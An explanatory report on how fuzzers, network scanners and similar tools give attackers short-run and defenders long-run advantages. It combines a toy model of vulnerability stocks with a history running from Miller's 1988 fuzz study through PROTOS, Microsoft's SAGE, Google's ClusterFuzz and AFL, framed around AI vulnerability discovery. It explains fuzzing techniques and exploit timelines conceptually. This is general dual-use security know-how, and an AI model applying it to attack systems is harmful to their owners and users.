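# Short-run and long-run effects of new security tools on attackers and defenders, from fuzzing to AI vulnerability discovery

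## What short-run and long-run advantage mean

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to steal data, take over a machine or stop a service. Attackers and defenders both search for flaws, often by the same methods, and a developer who finds one before an attacker does can remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an AI capability that helps attackers discover vulnerabilities quickly also helps defenders find and fix them.

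A new tool for finding vulnerabilities can give attackers or defenders a short-run advantage in the first months after it appears, and give the other side a long-run advantage once everybody has it. Fuzzing, which tests programs with masses of generated inputs, has been around long enough to show both effects. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect AI to follow the same course.

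### From a written mistake to an installed patch

A flaw's life cycle begins when a product ships with a programmer's mistake in it. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes what usually happens next. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it, perhaps only to the vendor or perhaps to a public mailing list. The vendor writes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. At some point an attacker automates the attack in a script, which people with little skill can then run. The cycle ends when hardly any machines still have the flaw or when attackers lose interest in it. The paper counts a flaw as a vulnerability only once the product is deployed, so it excludes mistakes that developers catch in their own testing.

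Knowing about a flaw does not yet get an attacker in. That takes an exploit, which is code or input that turns the vulnerability into a working attack. Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, separates private exploitation, when the discoverer and a small circle use a flaw quietly, from the public exploitation that follows disclosure. A vulnerability for which no fix is yet available is a zero-day. (Some writers keep the word for flaws that the developers do not know about.)

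A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and installation can take years. *Windows of Vulnerability* describes the case of phf, a small web program for looking up names and telephone numbers. The program failed to filter out one character, which let attackers run their own commands on the server. The flaw became public on 5 February 1996, and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. The first attack script appeared in June. Reported intrusions did not climb steeply until August, six months after the correction, and they continued until November 1998.

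Data on this sequence remain poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7% of them. They could show that patch evidence came after exploitation evidence for just 59, with a median gap of 7.6 days. Even those exploitation dates are mostly when a catalog listed the flaw as exploited, which may be long after the first attack.

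### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, add that the inputs must go beyond what the program expects. A fuzzer for a video player might start with a few valid files, alter some bytes, feed each altered file to the player, and repeat this millions of times. A component called the bug oracle checks whether a run has broken a security rule. Early fuzzers checked only whether the program crashed. When a fuzzer finds an input that triggers a fault, somebody still has to work out the cause and whether an attacker could use it.

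A coverage-guided fuzzer tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and mutates those further. Continuous fuzzing runs without pause on each new version of a program and files bug reports automatically. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Fuzzing Handbook* gives the example of OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. Many projects also use it to test proposed changes before accepting them.

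Anyone who can run a program can fuzz it, even without the vendor's help. Manès and colleagues write that attackers routinely use fuzzing, and that defenders adopted it partly to find flaws before attackers do.

### The balance, and two ways it can move

The offense-defense balance is how much attackers can achieve against defenders for a given effort on each side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, write it as a function F(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect from effort *A* against a defender's effort *D*. The balance can be measured by the attacker's success at a fixed ratio of efforts, or by the least effort the attacker needs to reach a fixed level of success. Either measure may change as both sides increase their effort. In their model of the search for flaws, increasing both efforts helps attackers at first and defenders later, a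 pattern they call OD-scaling.

People measure "success" in different units. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers money spent, damage done, coercive influence and inconvenience. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it is more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than which side the balance favors. For tools that find flaws, a workable unit is the number of flaws attackers find in a month. This measure is narrow because attackers do not use every flaw they find, and some flaws do far more harm than others.

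A transient advantage is the edge a new tool gives one side until the other adapts. A steady state is the balance that holds once both sides use the tool and the numbers of flaws added and removed have levelled out. Attackers may do better or worse in the new steady state than they did before the tool existed.

### An illustration: the stock of flaws

The numbers in this example are invented. Take a body of software with a stock of *S* flaws, the vulnerabilities that defenders have not yet removed. Developers add λ flaws a month with new code, and defenders remove a share δ of the stock, so that each month

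change in *S* = λ − δ*S*.

Each month, attackers find a share *a* of the stock, or *aS* flaws. This does not reduce *S*, because a flaw stays in the software until a defender removes it.

The stock stops changing when additions equal removals, at *S* = λ/δ. With λ = 10 and δ = 0.05, that is 200 flaws. If the stock is above or below 200, it moves back toward it, because defenders would remove 15 flaws a month at 300 and only 5 at 100, while 10 are added in either case. At 200 flaws, with *a* = 0.01, attackers find 2 a month.

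Now attackers get a tool that makes their search ten times as productive, so *a* rises to 0.1. Their transient advantage is that they find 20 flaws a month among the same 200.

Defenders then adopt the tool and δ rises to 0.5. In the first month they remove 100 flaws while developers add 10, which leaves 110. The stock falls to 65 the next month, then to about 43, and continues toward 20. Attackers' finds fall with it, from 20 a month to 11, then 6.5, and eventually back to 2.

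So equal gains restore the old level of security without improving on it. If attackers search ten times as well but only a tenth as many flaws remain, they do exactly as well as before. Anyone who judged security by the stock of flaws alone would see a 90% improvement.

The result changes if developers also run the tool on their code before release. Suppose this cuts λ from 10 to 2. The stock settles at 4, and attackers find 0.4 a month.

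| Stage | λ | δ | *a* | Stock *S* | Attackers find per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 200 | 2 |
| Only attackers have it | 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |
| Both have it, stock settled | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| Defenders also test before release | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

This arithmetic somewhat exaggerates the spike, because it counts a flaw again each time attackers find it. An alternative is to calculate the chance that attackers find a flaw before defenders do. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gives this chance as the attackers' discovery rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates. With the shares above, it is one in six before the tool, two in three while only attackers have it, and one in six again afterward. By this measure, the attackers' temporary gain is fourfold rather than tenfold after an initial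 rush through the old stock of flaws.

### Delay, relative gain and flaws caught before release

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on how long defenders take to adopt the tool, how much each side gains from it, and how many flaws developers catch before release.

The timing of adoption changes the short-run result but not the steady state. Each month that defenders lag behind attackers gives attackers 18 extra finds, and attackers make another 36 extra finds while the old stock is worked down. A three-month delay therefore gives them 90 extra finds, and a one-year delay gives them 252. If defenders instead adopt the tool six months before attackers do, the stock has dropped to about 23 flaws by the time attackers start, and attackers find about 2.3 in their first month instead of 20.

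The long-run rate at which attackers find flaws, *a*λ/δ a month, does change if one side improves more than the other. If the attackers' search improves tenfold and the defenders' removal only fivefold, attackers find 4 flaws a month permanently. There is some reason to expect attackers to gain more, because *a* covers only finding flaws, while δ covers everything from finding a flaw to getting the patch onto users' machines. A better fuzzer, for example, would not have protected the servers that were still running phf in 1998.

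Equal gains can also be worse than the example suggests. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, make attack, defense and the arrival of flaws all four times as fast. The stock of flaws stays the same size, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. The formula *a*λ/δ gives the same result, since quadrupling all three terms quadruples its value. The return to the old level therefore depends on λ staying the same, and a technology that also helps people write more code may raise it.

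Cosandal and colleagues get a harsher result from only doubling both sides' capabilities. In their main model, attackers working on a flaw attract more attackers. Initially, the number of attackers grows at a net rate of 0.15, slower than defenders discover flaws (0.25) or clear them from the patching queue (0.20), and an average flaw is exploited 34 times before it is patched. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the attackers' net growth rate to 0.55, just above the new discovery rate of 0.50. The expected number of exploits then becomes infinite, because the few flaws that defenders are slow to discover attract more and more attackers. This result depends largely on the assumption that the rate at which attackers finish and leave doesn't change when capabilities double, so doubling the rate at which they arrive more than triples net growth. The infinite value is best read as a warning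 about slow discovery. The paper's other model, in which attackers gradually lose interest, doesn't produce this runaway growth.

Before release, defenders can usually look for flaws without racing attackers, because outsiders cannot search code that hasn't shipped. (Open-source projects, which develop in public, are a partial exception.) CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, uses the engineers' phrase "shift left" for moving security work to early stages of development, before attackers can reach the flaw. In the example, this is the only change that takes attackers below their old level when both sides gain equally from the tool. By itself, though, it works slowly. With δ still at 0.05, cutting λ to 2 would bring the stock of flaws down from 200 toward 40, but getting halfway would take more than a year, because testing new code doesn't remove flaws from code already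 in use.

### A cap on monthly fixes

In the example, defenders remove a fixed share of the stock, however large it is. Some evidence supports this. Cyentia, a security research firm, found that organizations close roughly one in ten of their open vulnerabilities each month, whatever their size. But this finding compares different organizations, and the larger ones presumably have more staff, so a team whose list grows tenfold overnight may not fix ten times as many.

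For a single team, it may be more accurate to assume a fixed number of repairs a month. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Money can raise the limit. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws, but also that outages at several large organizations in November 2026 suggested that hurried patches were breaking things.

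In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) builds such a limit into a model similar to the one above, but separates undiscovered flaws from known but unfixed ones. Faster discovery moves flaws from the first group to the second, and the total falls only as fast as people fix them. Faghani distinguishes a "transient discovery shock", the rush of findings from old code, from the steady flow of findings from new code. A team can work through the shock if it can fix flaws faster than that steady flow arrives.

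If defenders in the illustration can fix at most 20 flaws a month once they adopt the tool, the stock falls by only 10 a month and takes 16 months to go from 200 to 40, where the cap stops mattering. Attackers still eventually return to 2 finds a month, but they make 172 extra finds before then, rather than the 36 they make without a cap. With a cap of 10, equal to the number of new flaws each month, the stock never falls, so attackers keep finding 20 a month and their transient advantage becomes permanent. With any lower cap, the stock grows without limit, so there is no steady state.

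A cap on fixes also makes testing before release more valuable. If testing lowers λ to 2, a team that can make only 10 fixes a month still reduces the stock by 8 a month, taking it from 200 to 20 in just under two years.

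## 1988 to 2010: Fuzzers and scanners before most vendors used them

The first fuzzer was developed in a university class, and its makers gave it away along with a list of the bugs it had found. Attackers and vendors could have started using it at the same time, but most vendors took more than a decade. It is much harder to establish what attackers did in those years.

### Random input on Unix

In the fall of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. He expected the storm to add stray characters to what he typed, but was surprised that they crashed text editors and other common programs. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter of a textbook he co-wrote, recounts that he offered the puzzle as a project in his graduate class. Three teams tried it and one succeeded.

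That team's program, fuzz, produced random characters to feed into the program under test. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, used streams of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bytes, with or without unprintable characters and with or without the zero byte. A second program, ptyjig, imitated a terminal so that they could test interactive programs such as editors. They counted a test as a failure only if the program hung or crashed and left a memory dump, so wrong output didn't count.

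For the 1990 paper "An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities", Barton Miller and his colleagues fed random input to 88 utilities, most of them on six versions of Unix. On each version, between 24% and 33% of the utilities tested failed, including vi and emacs, the most popular screen editors. The researchers judged IBM's AIX to be as prone to these failures as the other versions, even though it had been through commercial product testing.

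One of the most common mistakes was to copy input into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fit. An attacker can sometimes use this mistake to overwrite memory and take control of the program. The Morris worm, which spread across the internet in November 1988, got into many machines through gets, a standard input function that cannot limit how much it reads. The same function caused crashes in two of the tested utilities, ftp and telnet. The study was about reliability, but it mentions the search for security holes as an idea for later work and credits the idea to an anonymous referee.

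Miller and colleagues published the tools, random inputs and suggested fixes from their first fuzzing study. Five years later, *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found about 40% of the bugs from that study still present in exactly the same form, although people had downloaded more than 2,000 copies of the tools and bug lists by then. The researchers found it hard to understand why a vendor would turn down free improvements in reliability.

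The three commercial systems the researchers retested had improved, but free software still did much better, with failure rates of 6% for the GNU utilities and 9% for Linux, against an average of 23% for seven commercial systems. The researchers suggested that one reason was how bugs were reported. A report for free software usually went to a named person who cared about the program, while a report to a large company went to an anonymous address and a repair might take a year.

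The 1995 study also sent random data to network services on three systems and crashed none of them, although the group had crashed two such services in informal tests a few years earlier. The network results matter more for security than the utilities' failures because an attacker elsewhere on the internet could send data straight to a network service. Getting bad input into a text formatter usually required an account on the machine or an unwary user. The utilities' high failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how easily a stranger could break in.

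*Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), another chapter of the same textbook, brings the command-line results together. These are the shares of utilities that crashed or hung on systems the group tested more than once, plus FreeBSD:

| System | 1990 | 1995 | 2006 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunOS | 29% | 23% | – | – |
| HP-UX | 33% | 18% | – | – |
| AIX | 24% | 20% | – | – |
| Linux | – | 9% | – | 12% |
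| macOS | – | – | 7% | 16% |
| FreeBSD | – | – | – | 19% |

Harder tests partly explain the increases for Linux and macOS. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) used inputs of up to about 100 million characters, up from an earlier limit of 100,000 bytes. Three of the nine Linux failures needed inputs above the old limit. Without those three, the Linux failure rate is 6 of 74 utilities, or 8%, close to the 9% of 1995. The list of utilities had also changed, so the safest conclusion is that 25 years of fuzzing had brought no clear improvement in these programs.

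The crashes in the zsh shell and the ctags indexing tool came from mistakes that programmers seem to have made in 1994, while the bug in ftp dated from 2019. In *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), the security company Trail of Bits describes a similar exercise, running the original tools on a then-current version of Ubuntu Linux. A free tool had been available the whole time, but it could only reduce the number of flaws in programs that somebody regularly tested and repaired.

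### PROTOS and the SNMP flaws of 2002

Fuzzing became urgent security work through a group at the University of Oulu in Finland. The group's PROTOS project built suites of malformed messages for particular network protocols. Each message broke the protocol's rules in chosen places, for example with a value of an impossible length, so it got further into a program than random bytes would. In *Re: it's here*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, Jon O. (2002) explained that the group released its suites so that customers and vendors could find simple flaws more easily.

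In 2001 the group tested products that used LDAP, a protocol for looking up entries in directories, and found flaws in several. It then turned to SNMP, the protocol that administrators use to monitor and configure routers, switches, printers and other network devices. One test suite exposed flaws in products from many manufacturers. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinated the response. According to its *Multiple vulnerabilities in SNMPv1 request handling* (2002), some of the flaws could stop a device from working and others might let an attacker take it over. InternetNews' *CERT Warns of Flaw in Popular Network Protocol* reported that more than 240 vendors were contacted before the announcement.

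Vendors got very different amounts of warning. CERT/CC's records show that 3Com was warned on 20 September 2001, nearly five months before the public advisory of 12 February 2002. Several others were warned on 9 or 10 January, and Avaya on 24 January, 19 days before the advisory. ADTRAN, a maker of network equipment, was warned on 10 January but said it began running the tests in response to the February advisory.

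Rumors of the flaws were spreading before the advisory appeared. On 7 February, the writer of one message guessed that the problem was just unchanged default passwords. Donkers (2002) answered the thread in *Re: new SNMP vuln?* after the advisory came out. *Host of SNMP vulnerabilities threatens Internet* (Otter, 2002) reported that CERT/CC went public because it feared that knowledge of the flaws was spreading quickly. Computerworld reported CERT/CC's warning that information had begun to surface among attackers and that large outages could disable significant parts of the global network.

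The test suite was free to download, so it could also help attackers. It contained no working exploits, but Tina Bird, a security architect at Counterpane, said researchers working with the SANS Institute had needed only about two hours to exploit one of the flaws and gain full control of several versions of Linux. She thought it safe to assume that others had done the same.

Large vendors such as Microsoft and Cisco had released patches by the morning after the advisory. Smaller vendors took longer. CNT, which made storage networking equipment, scheduled its fixes for April and May, and BinTec expected its final release in June. So some customers had no patch for two to four months after anyone could download the tests, although they could block SNMP traffic at the edge of their networks. The feared large outage did not happen. Smaller attacks would have been easy to miss, since a router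 crash caused by an attack looks much like one caused by a fault.

PROTOS also changed how some vendors worked. CNT promised to run the suite on every new release to avoid introducing more flaws of the same kind. Once a vendor did this, the suite mainly helped defenders, because an attacker who ran it against the new release would find nothing the vendor hadn't already seen.

### Browsers and document files, 2004 to 2006

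Firewalls could block outsiders' access to SNMP, but users opened web pages and email attachments from outside. Browsers and document readers also have to interpret complicated input, which makes them good targets for a fuzzer. In October 2004 the security researcher Michal Zalewski released mangleme, a small program that generated broken web pages. In his own tests, it quickly crashed most browsers, but not Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

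Other people kept running it, and within days one of them found a way to crash Internet Explorer with an overlong name in an IFRAME, the element that displays one page inside another. A working exploit was public by 2 November. On 8 November criminals began spreading Bofra, a worm that used the flaw to infect people who clicked a link in an email. Microsoft released a patch for the affected versions on 1 December, a little over three weeks after the worm began spreading. People who had already moved to Windows XP Service Pack 2, released that August, were not vulnerable to it.

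In 2005, Michael Sutton and Adam Greene of the security company iDefense released fuzzers for document and image files. The following year, attackers sent selected victims Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that exploited flaws Microsoft had not yet patched.

H. D. Moore, who had founded the Metasploit project for writing and sharing exploits, then set out to show how many browser flaws were left. He published one flaw each day in July 2006, which he called the Month of Browser Bugs. Most were in Internet Explorer, and many were simple crashes. Some were in ActiveX, Microsoft's system for browser add-ons, and he had found almost all of these with his own fuzzer, AxMan, which he released soon afterward.

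One of these bugs, published on 18 July, involved an ActiveX component for displaying folder icons. At first it looked like only a crash. By late September an exploit was public and criminals were using it on malicious websites, and Microsoft released a patch on 10 October. The flaw had been public for twelve weeks by then, and attackers seem to have used it for roughly the last two, so Microsoft could have patched it before the attacks began if it had treated the crash as dangerous from the start.

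### Microsoft's fuzzing rules and SAGE

By then Microsoft had begun its own fuzzing. In 2004 it made the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security rules, compulsory across the company. The rules later required fuzzing of every product interface that accepts data from an untrusted source. Most of this was black-box fuzzing, which alters inputs without using knowledge of how the program works.

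Black-box fuzzing has trouble with rare conditions. Suppose a program adds 3 to a 32-bit number and crashes if the result is 13. A random number has about one chance in 4.3 billion of causing the crash. Microsoft's SAGE tool runs the program once, say with the number 0, and records the condition it satisfied: *x* + 3 ≠ 13. SAGE then reverses the condition and passes it to a solver, which returns *x* = 10. In a real program, one run involves many such conditions. SAGE reverses them one at a time, so a single slow analysis can yield thousands of new inputs. It tries these, picks the one that reaches the most new code, and repeats the process with it. Its developers called this white-box fuzzing.

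In April 2007, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw in how Windows read animated cursor files. A security researcher had reported the flaw to Microsoft the previous December, and it became public after attack code appeared. Microsoft had fuzzed this part of Windows extensively and missed the flaw, but SAGE found it in a later test. Starting from an ordinary cursor file, SAGE took 7 hours and 36 minutes and 7,706 tests on a single processor core to produce one that caused a crash. The developers already knew which component to target, but SAGE had no information about the file format.

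Microsoft first released SAGE internally that same month. Godefroid reported in the slides for the 2008 conference paper *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* that SAGE had since found dozens of new security bugs, most of which black-box fuzzers and automatic code checkers had missed. From 2008 Microsoft ran it day and night on more than 100 machines. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2012) credits SAGE with one-third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7.

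That figure covers only bugs found by file fuzzing, not all flaws in Windows 7, and it comes from the people who built the tool. It is still impressive because Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so it found bugs that earlier tests had missed. Microsoft could also fix them before Windows 7 shipped in 2009, which corresponds to a lower λ in the earlier example.

Unlike fuzz and PROTOS, SAGE stayed inside Microsoft. Attackers could in principle have built something similar, since SAGE works on compiled programs and doesn't need the source code, but few people seem to have tried. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing*, no fuzzer in common use today is white-box. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which is much simpler to build, spread instead.

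Other vendors were further behind, and even Microsoft's software still had flaws that simple fuzzing could find. In March 2010 Charlie Miller, a security researcher unrelated to Barton Miller, presented the results of fuzzing Adobe Reader, Apple's Preview, Microsoft PowerPoint and OpenOffice. The core of his fuzzer was five lines of Python that changed random bytes in ordinary files. Over a few weeks on a handful of computers, it found about twenty flaws that he believed attackers could exploit. He declined to give them to the vendors because he thought they would fix only the bugs he reported. Instead, he explained his method and told the companies to find the flaws themselves. Apple and Adobe had the source code and far more computers than he did, so his results are good evidence that vendors were neglecting simple fuzzing more than twenty years after the first fuzzer.

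### Did attackers gain first?

Barton Miller's students, the Oulu group, Zalewski, Moore and Charlie Miller were all outsiders who found flaws that the vendors' own testing had missed, and most of them used simple tools. But none of them was attacking anyone. Their work shows that a competent attacker with a fuzzer could have found many flaws, but not how many attackers had fuzzers.

Criminals are known to have used at least two flaws that researchers found by fuzzing: the IFRAME flaw of 2004 and, very probably, the folder-icon flaw of 2006. In both cases someone else had already published the flaw. The criminals benefited from the researchers' fuzzers and the vendor's delay, and there is no sign that they did any fuzzing themselves.

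Attackers left almost no record of their fuzzing from these years. In a later mailing-list post about hacking, a writer who signs as dave remembers when fuzzing "was just sending long strings to RPC programs", which take requests from other machines. The post suggests that hackers fuzzed early, but it gives no dates or results. Manès and colleagues call fuzzing a routine method among attackers, but they were writing in 2018.

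An exploit doesn't show how its author found the flaw. The Office files of 2006 appeared just after file fuzzers became widely available, which hints that attackers used them, but someone reading the program's code could have found the same flaws. The evidence on governments is no better. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, used several flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. Many people attribute it to the United States and Israel, but no outsider has established how its makers found those flaws.

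Settling the question would require a monthly count of the flaws attackers found before and after they started fuzzing. Nobody has published such a count, and the people who could have kept one had good reason to keep it secret. The lack of evidence that attackers used fuzzing heavily is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't.

It is plausible that fuzzing helped attackers first and defenders later, as is commonly said, but only parts of that account are documented. In the documented cases from before 2002, researchers found flaws and vendors left many of them in place. In those from 2004 to 2006, criminals got a few weeks' use out of particular flaws that fuzzers had exposed. Both are consistent with a temporary advantage for attackers. Its size is unknown, but its cause is clearer. Vendors adopted free tools late and sometimes took months to fix flaws that others had found. Attackers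 never had exclusive use of the tools, and in the SNMP case vendors even had a head start.

### Two other tools that people feared

Fuzzing caused little public alarm when it appeared, but the network scanner SATAN caused a great deal. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, on 5 April 1995. It examined the machines on a network for well-known weaknesses, such as outdated mail software or files shared without restriction, and displayed the results in a web browser. Newspapers compared the release to handing out rocket launchers, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over it. Critics expected people with no skill to use SATAN to break into machines everywhere.

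Defenders had warning because Farmer and Venema had announced the release date. Two days before the release, CERT/CC published advice on the weaknesses SATAN checked for. A US Department of Energy team soon offered a program called Courtney, which alerted administrators when someone scanned their machines.

The wave of break-ins that critics predicted did not come. CERT/CC's count of reported incidents had jumped from 1,334 in 1993 to 2,340 in 1994, before SATAN existed. It then rose only slightly, to 2,412 in 1995 and 2,573 in 1996, although the internet was growing fast. The figures include only incidents that people noticed and reported, so they could omit a good deal of quiet misuse, but they do rule out a flood of obvious attacks.

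Defenders were slow to use SATAN too. At the end of 1996 Farmer used it to survey about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks, newspapers and government agencies, and found serious potential weaknesses in almost two-thirds of them. That was nearly twice the rate among machines he had picked at random. Regular scanning didn't become a routine requirement until the next decade. Nessus, a free scanner with much broader coverage, appeared in 1998. From the end of 2004, the payment card industry's security standard required merchants to have their networks scanned every three months.

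Firesheep made a known attack easy enough for anyone to use. Many websites encrypted only the login page and sent everything else unencrypted, including the session cookie, a short piece of data that identifies the logged-in user. Anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and act as that user. Researchers had demonstrated tools for this in 2007, but few sites changed anything. On 24 October 2010 Eric Butler released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser that listed the names and photographs of people nearby whose sessions were exposed and opened their accounts with a double-click. Butler said he wanted to force websites to encrypt everything.

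People downloaded Firesheep more than 100,000 times in about a day, and commentators expected widespread hijacking in cafés and airports. Some hijacking certainly happened, since many downloaders tried the tool on strangers. No one knows how much, because copying a cookie sent over Wi-Fi leaves no trace and the hijacker looks like a normal user to the website.

The large sites responded quickly compared with the other cases. Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011, three months after the release, and Twitter did so in March. Twitter made encryption the default in early 2012 and Facebook in mid-2013. Attackers kept some advantage for up to three years, but it shrank with each site that switched. Facebook could protect hundreds of millions of people by changing its own servers, whereas the makers of SNMP devices had to persuade each customer to install a patch.

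## 2011 to 2016: Coverage-guided fuzzing and the first continuous services

In 2010 Charlie Miller found flaws in four well-known programs with a few computers. A year later Google ran the same basic method, making small changes to sample files, on 2,000 processor cores. Over the next five years fuzzers became much better at reaching code deep inside a program, and anyone could download the best of them. Google also began running fuzzers continuously, first on its own browser and then on other people's software. The better fuzzers helped both attackers and defenders, but the continuous services mostly helped defenders.

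### Flash and Chrome

Google's Chrome browser included Flash Player, Adobe's program for showing animations and video on web pages. *Fuzzing at scale* (2011) describes how Google tested Flash Player. The team downloaded 20 terabytes of Flash files that Google had indexed on the web. Then 2,000 processor cores spent a week recording which parts of Flash Player each file reached and choosing a minimal set of about 20,000 files that together reached all the same parts. The cores spent three more weeks flipping bits and making other changes in those files.

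This produced about 400 distinct kinds of crash. Adobe first sorted them into 106 bugs, then found that some were duplicates. In August 2011 it released an update with about 80 code changes. Nobody checked how many of the crashes an attacker could have exploited, so the number of real vulnerabilities is unknown.

The three weeks of mutation would have taken a single core 115 years, but a rich attacker could have rented the machines. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, all four weeks would have cost about $67,000. The collection of Flash files was harder to replicate. An anonymous commenter on Google's post, who evidently also hunted for bugs, complained that outsiders had no legitimate way to get such a collection, and added that Google had eliminated a couple of bugs the commenter had found. One such comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the flaws were already known outside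 Google and Adobe.

Google tested Chrome with ClusterFuzz, a system it had built in 2009. By April 2012, ClusterFuzz was running about 6,000 copies of the browser at once and trying some 50 million test cases a day, according to Chromium's *Fuzzing for Security* (2012). The system always fetched a recent working version of the code, so it could catch new mistakes soon after programmers made them.

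ClusterFuzz came fully online at the end of 2011, and by April 2012 it had detected 95 vulnerabilities. Developers fixed 44 of these before they reached a stable release, the version that most people use. Like fixes for the bugs SAGE found in Windows 7, those 44 fixes count as a reduction in λ. Most of the other 51 vulnerabilities had presumably already shipped, so fixing them reduced the existing stock. ClusterFuzz kept growing, and Google's *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (2019) reports that it ran on more than 25,000 cores.

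### Sanitizers

A fuzzer can only report faults it detects, and many memory errors don't crash the program. Suppose a program sets aside 10 bytes of memory and then reads 20. The extra 10 bytes usually hold other data that the program is allowed to read, so it keeps running and the fuzzer records a normal run. But if the program sends those bytes to a stranger, it may reveal a password.

AddressSanitizer, which Google released in 2011, stops a program at the first wrong byte it accesses. When a developer recompiles the program with it, the compiler inserts a check at each memory access. A special memory allocator also leaves a strip of forbidden bytes, called a redzone, around every block of memory it allocates. Chromium (2011) calls this "poisoning" the redzone. In the example, the eleventh byte lies in the redzone, so the check fails and the program stops with a report of where the error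 happened. AddressSanitizer also delays reusing freed memory so that it can catch programs that still try to use it.

Valgrind, an older tool, could detect many of the same errors as AddressSanitizer, but it made Chromium's tests at least ten times slower. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) reports an average slowdown of 73% for the newer tool. A fuzzer that normally runs 1,000 tests a second would run nearly 600 with AddressSanitizer, but at most 100 with Valgrind. In its first ten months, AddressSanitizer found 201 uses of freed memory and 88 out-of-bounds accesses in Chromium (Vyukov, 2013).

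AddressSanitizer requires recompiling the program, which gives makers of closed-source software an advantage over outsiders. Adobe could use it on Flash Player, while an attacker without the source code had to use slower tools. Attackers did not have this disadvantage with open-source software, since they could compile the code themselves.

### How AFL works

In 2013 Michal Zalewski, the author of mangleme and by then a Google employee, released a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). AFL uses coverage after every test, whereas the Flash team had used it only once, to choose its starting files.

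AFL's documentation sets out a simple loop:

1. The user supplies one or more seed inputs, such as a small image file, and AFL puts them in a queue.
2. AFL takes the next input from the queue and trims it as far as it can without changing how the program behaves.
3. It makes many altered copies. At first it works through orderly changes, such as flipping each bit in turn or adding small numbers. Later it combines random changes and splices inputs together.
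4. It runs the program on each copy. Extra instructions, which AFL added at every branch point when it compiled the program, record which branches the program takes and roughly how often.
5. If a copy makes the program take a new branch, or take a known branch a markedly different number of times, AFL adds that copy to the queue. It throws away copies that do neither, and saves any that cause a crash for a person to look at.
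6. It goes back to step 2 and continues until somebody stops it.

AFL records a branch as a pair of places in the code, where the program came from and where it went, so it can distinguish two runs that visit the same places in a different order. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* explains that vulnerabilities more often come from an unexpected step between two states than from merely reaching a new piece of code. AFL also counts how many times a run takes each branch, but it puts the counts into coarse groups such as 4 to 7 or 32 to 127, so it doesn't keep an input just because it makes a loop run 48 times instead of 47.

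A tiny parser shows why this works so well. Suppose it reads four bytes, checks them in order against F, U, Z and Z, and stops at the first mismatch. If all four match, a bug makes it crash. A blind fuzzer that tries random four-byte inputs has a one in 4.3 billion (256⁴) chance of triggering the crash on each try, the same odds as in the SAGE example. At 1,000 tests a second, that takes 50 days on average.

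Now suppose a guided fuzzer starts with AAAA and changes one random byte to a random value each time. It picks the first byte one time in 4 and turns it into F one time in 256, so it needs about 1,024 tries to produce FAAA. This input passes the first check and takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and works from there. Each remaining letter takes about 1,024 more tries, as the fuzzer finds FUAA, then FUZA, and then FUZZ, which crashes the parser after a total of about 4,096 tries, or four seconds. If the fuzzer divides its time equally among all the inputs in its queue, instead of always using the newest, it needs about 10,000 tries, or ten seconds.

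Every extra check multiplies a blind fuzzer's work by 256, because it has to get all the bytes right at once, while a guided fuzzer can get them right one at a time. The table gives the average number of tries, assuming that the input has one byte per check and that the guided fuzzer always works from its newest input.

| Checks in a row | Blind fuzzer | Guided fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
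| 2 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 4,096 |
| 8 | 18 billion billion | 16,384 |

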